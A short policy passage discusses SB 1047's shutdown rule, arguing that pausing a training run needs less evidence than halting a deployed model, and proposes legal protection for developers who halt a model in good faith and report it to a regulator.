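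SB 1047's shutdown rule covered both training and deployed models. No customer depends on a training run, so a government could reasonably pause one first and examine the evidence afterwards. Halting a deployed model this way could interrupt thousands of businesses. A law covering both should therefore require less evidence to stop a training run than to halt a deployed model, and should require officials to consider who relies on a deployed model before they order a halt.

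Neither proposal, as described, would help a developer that halted a model on its own evidence, without a government order to excuse the halt. A new law could protect such a developer from customers' claims if it acted in good faith, recorded its evidence and reported the halt to a regulator within, say, 24 hours. The regulator could withdraw the protection if the evidence showed only an ordinary outage.
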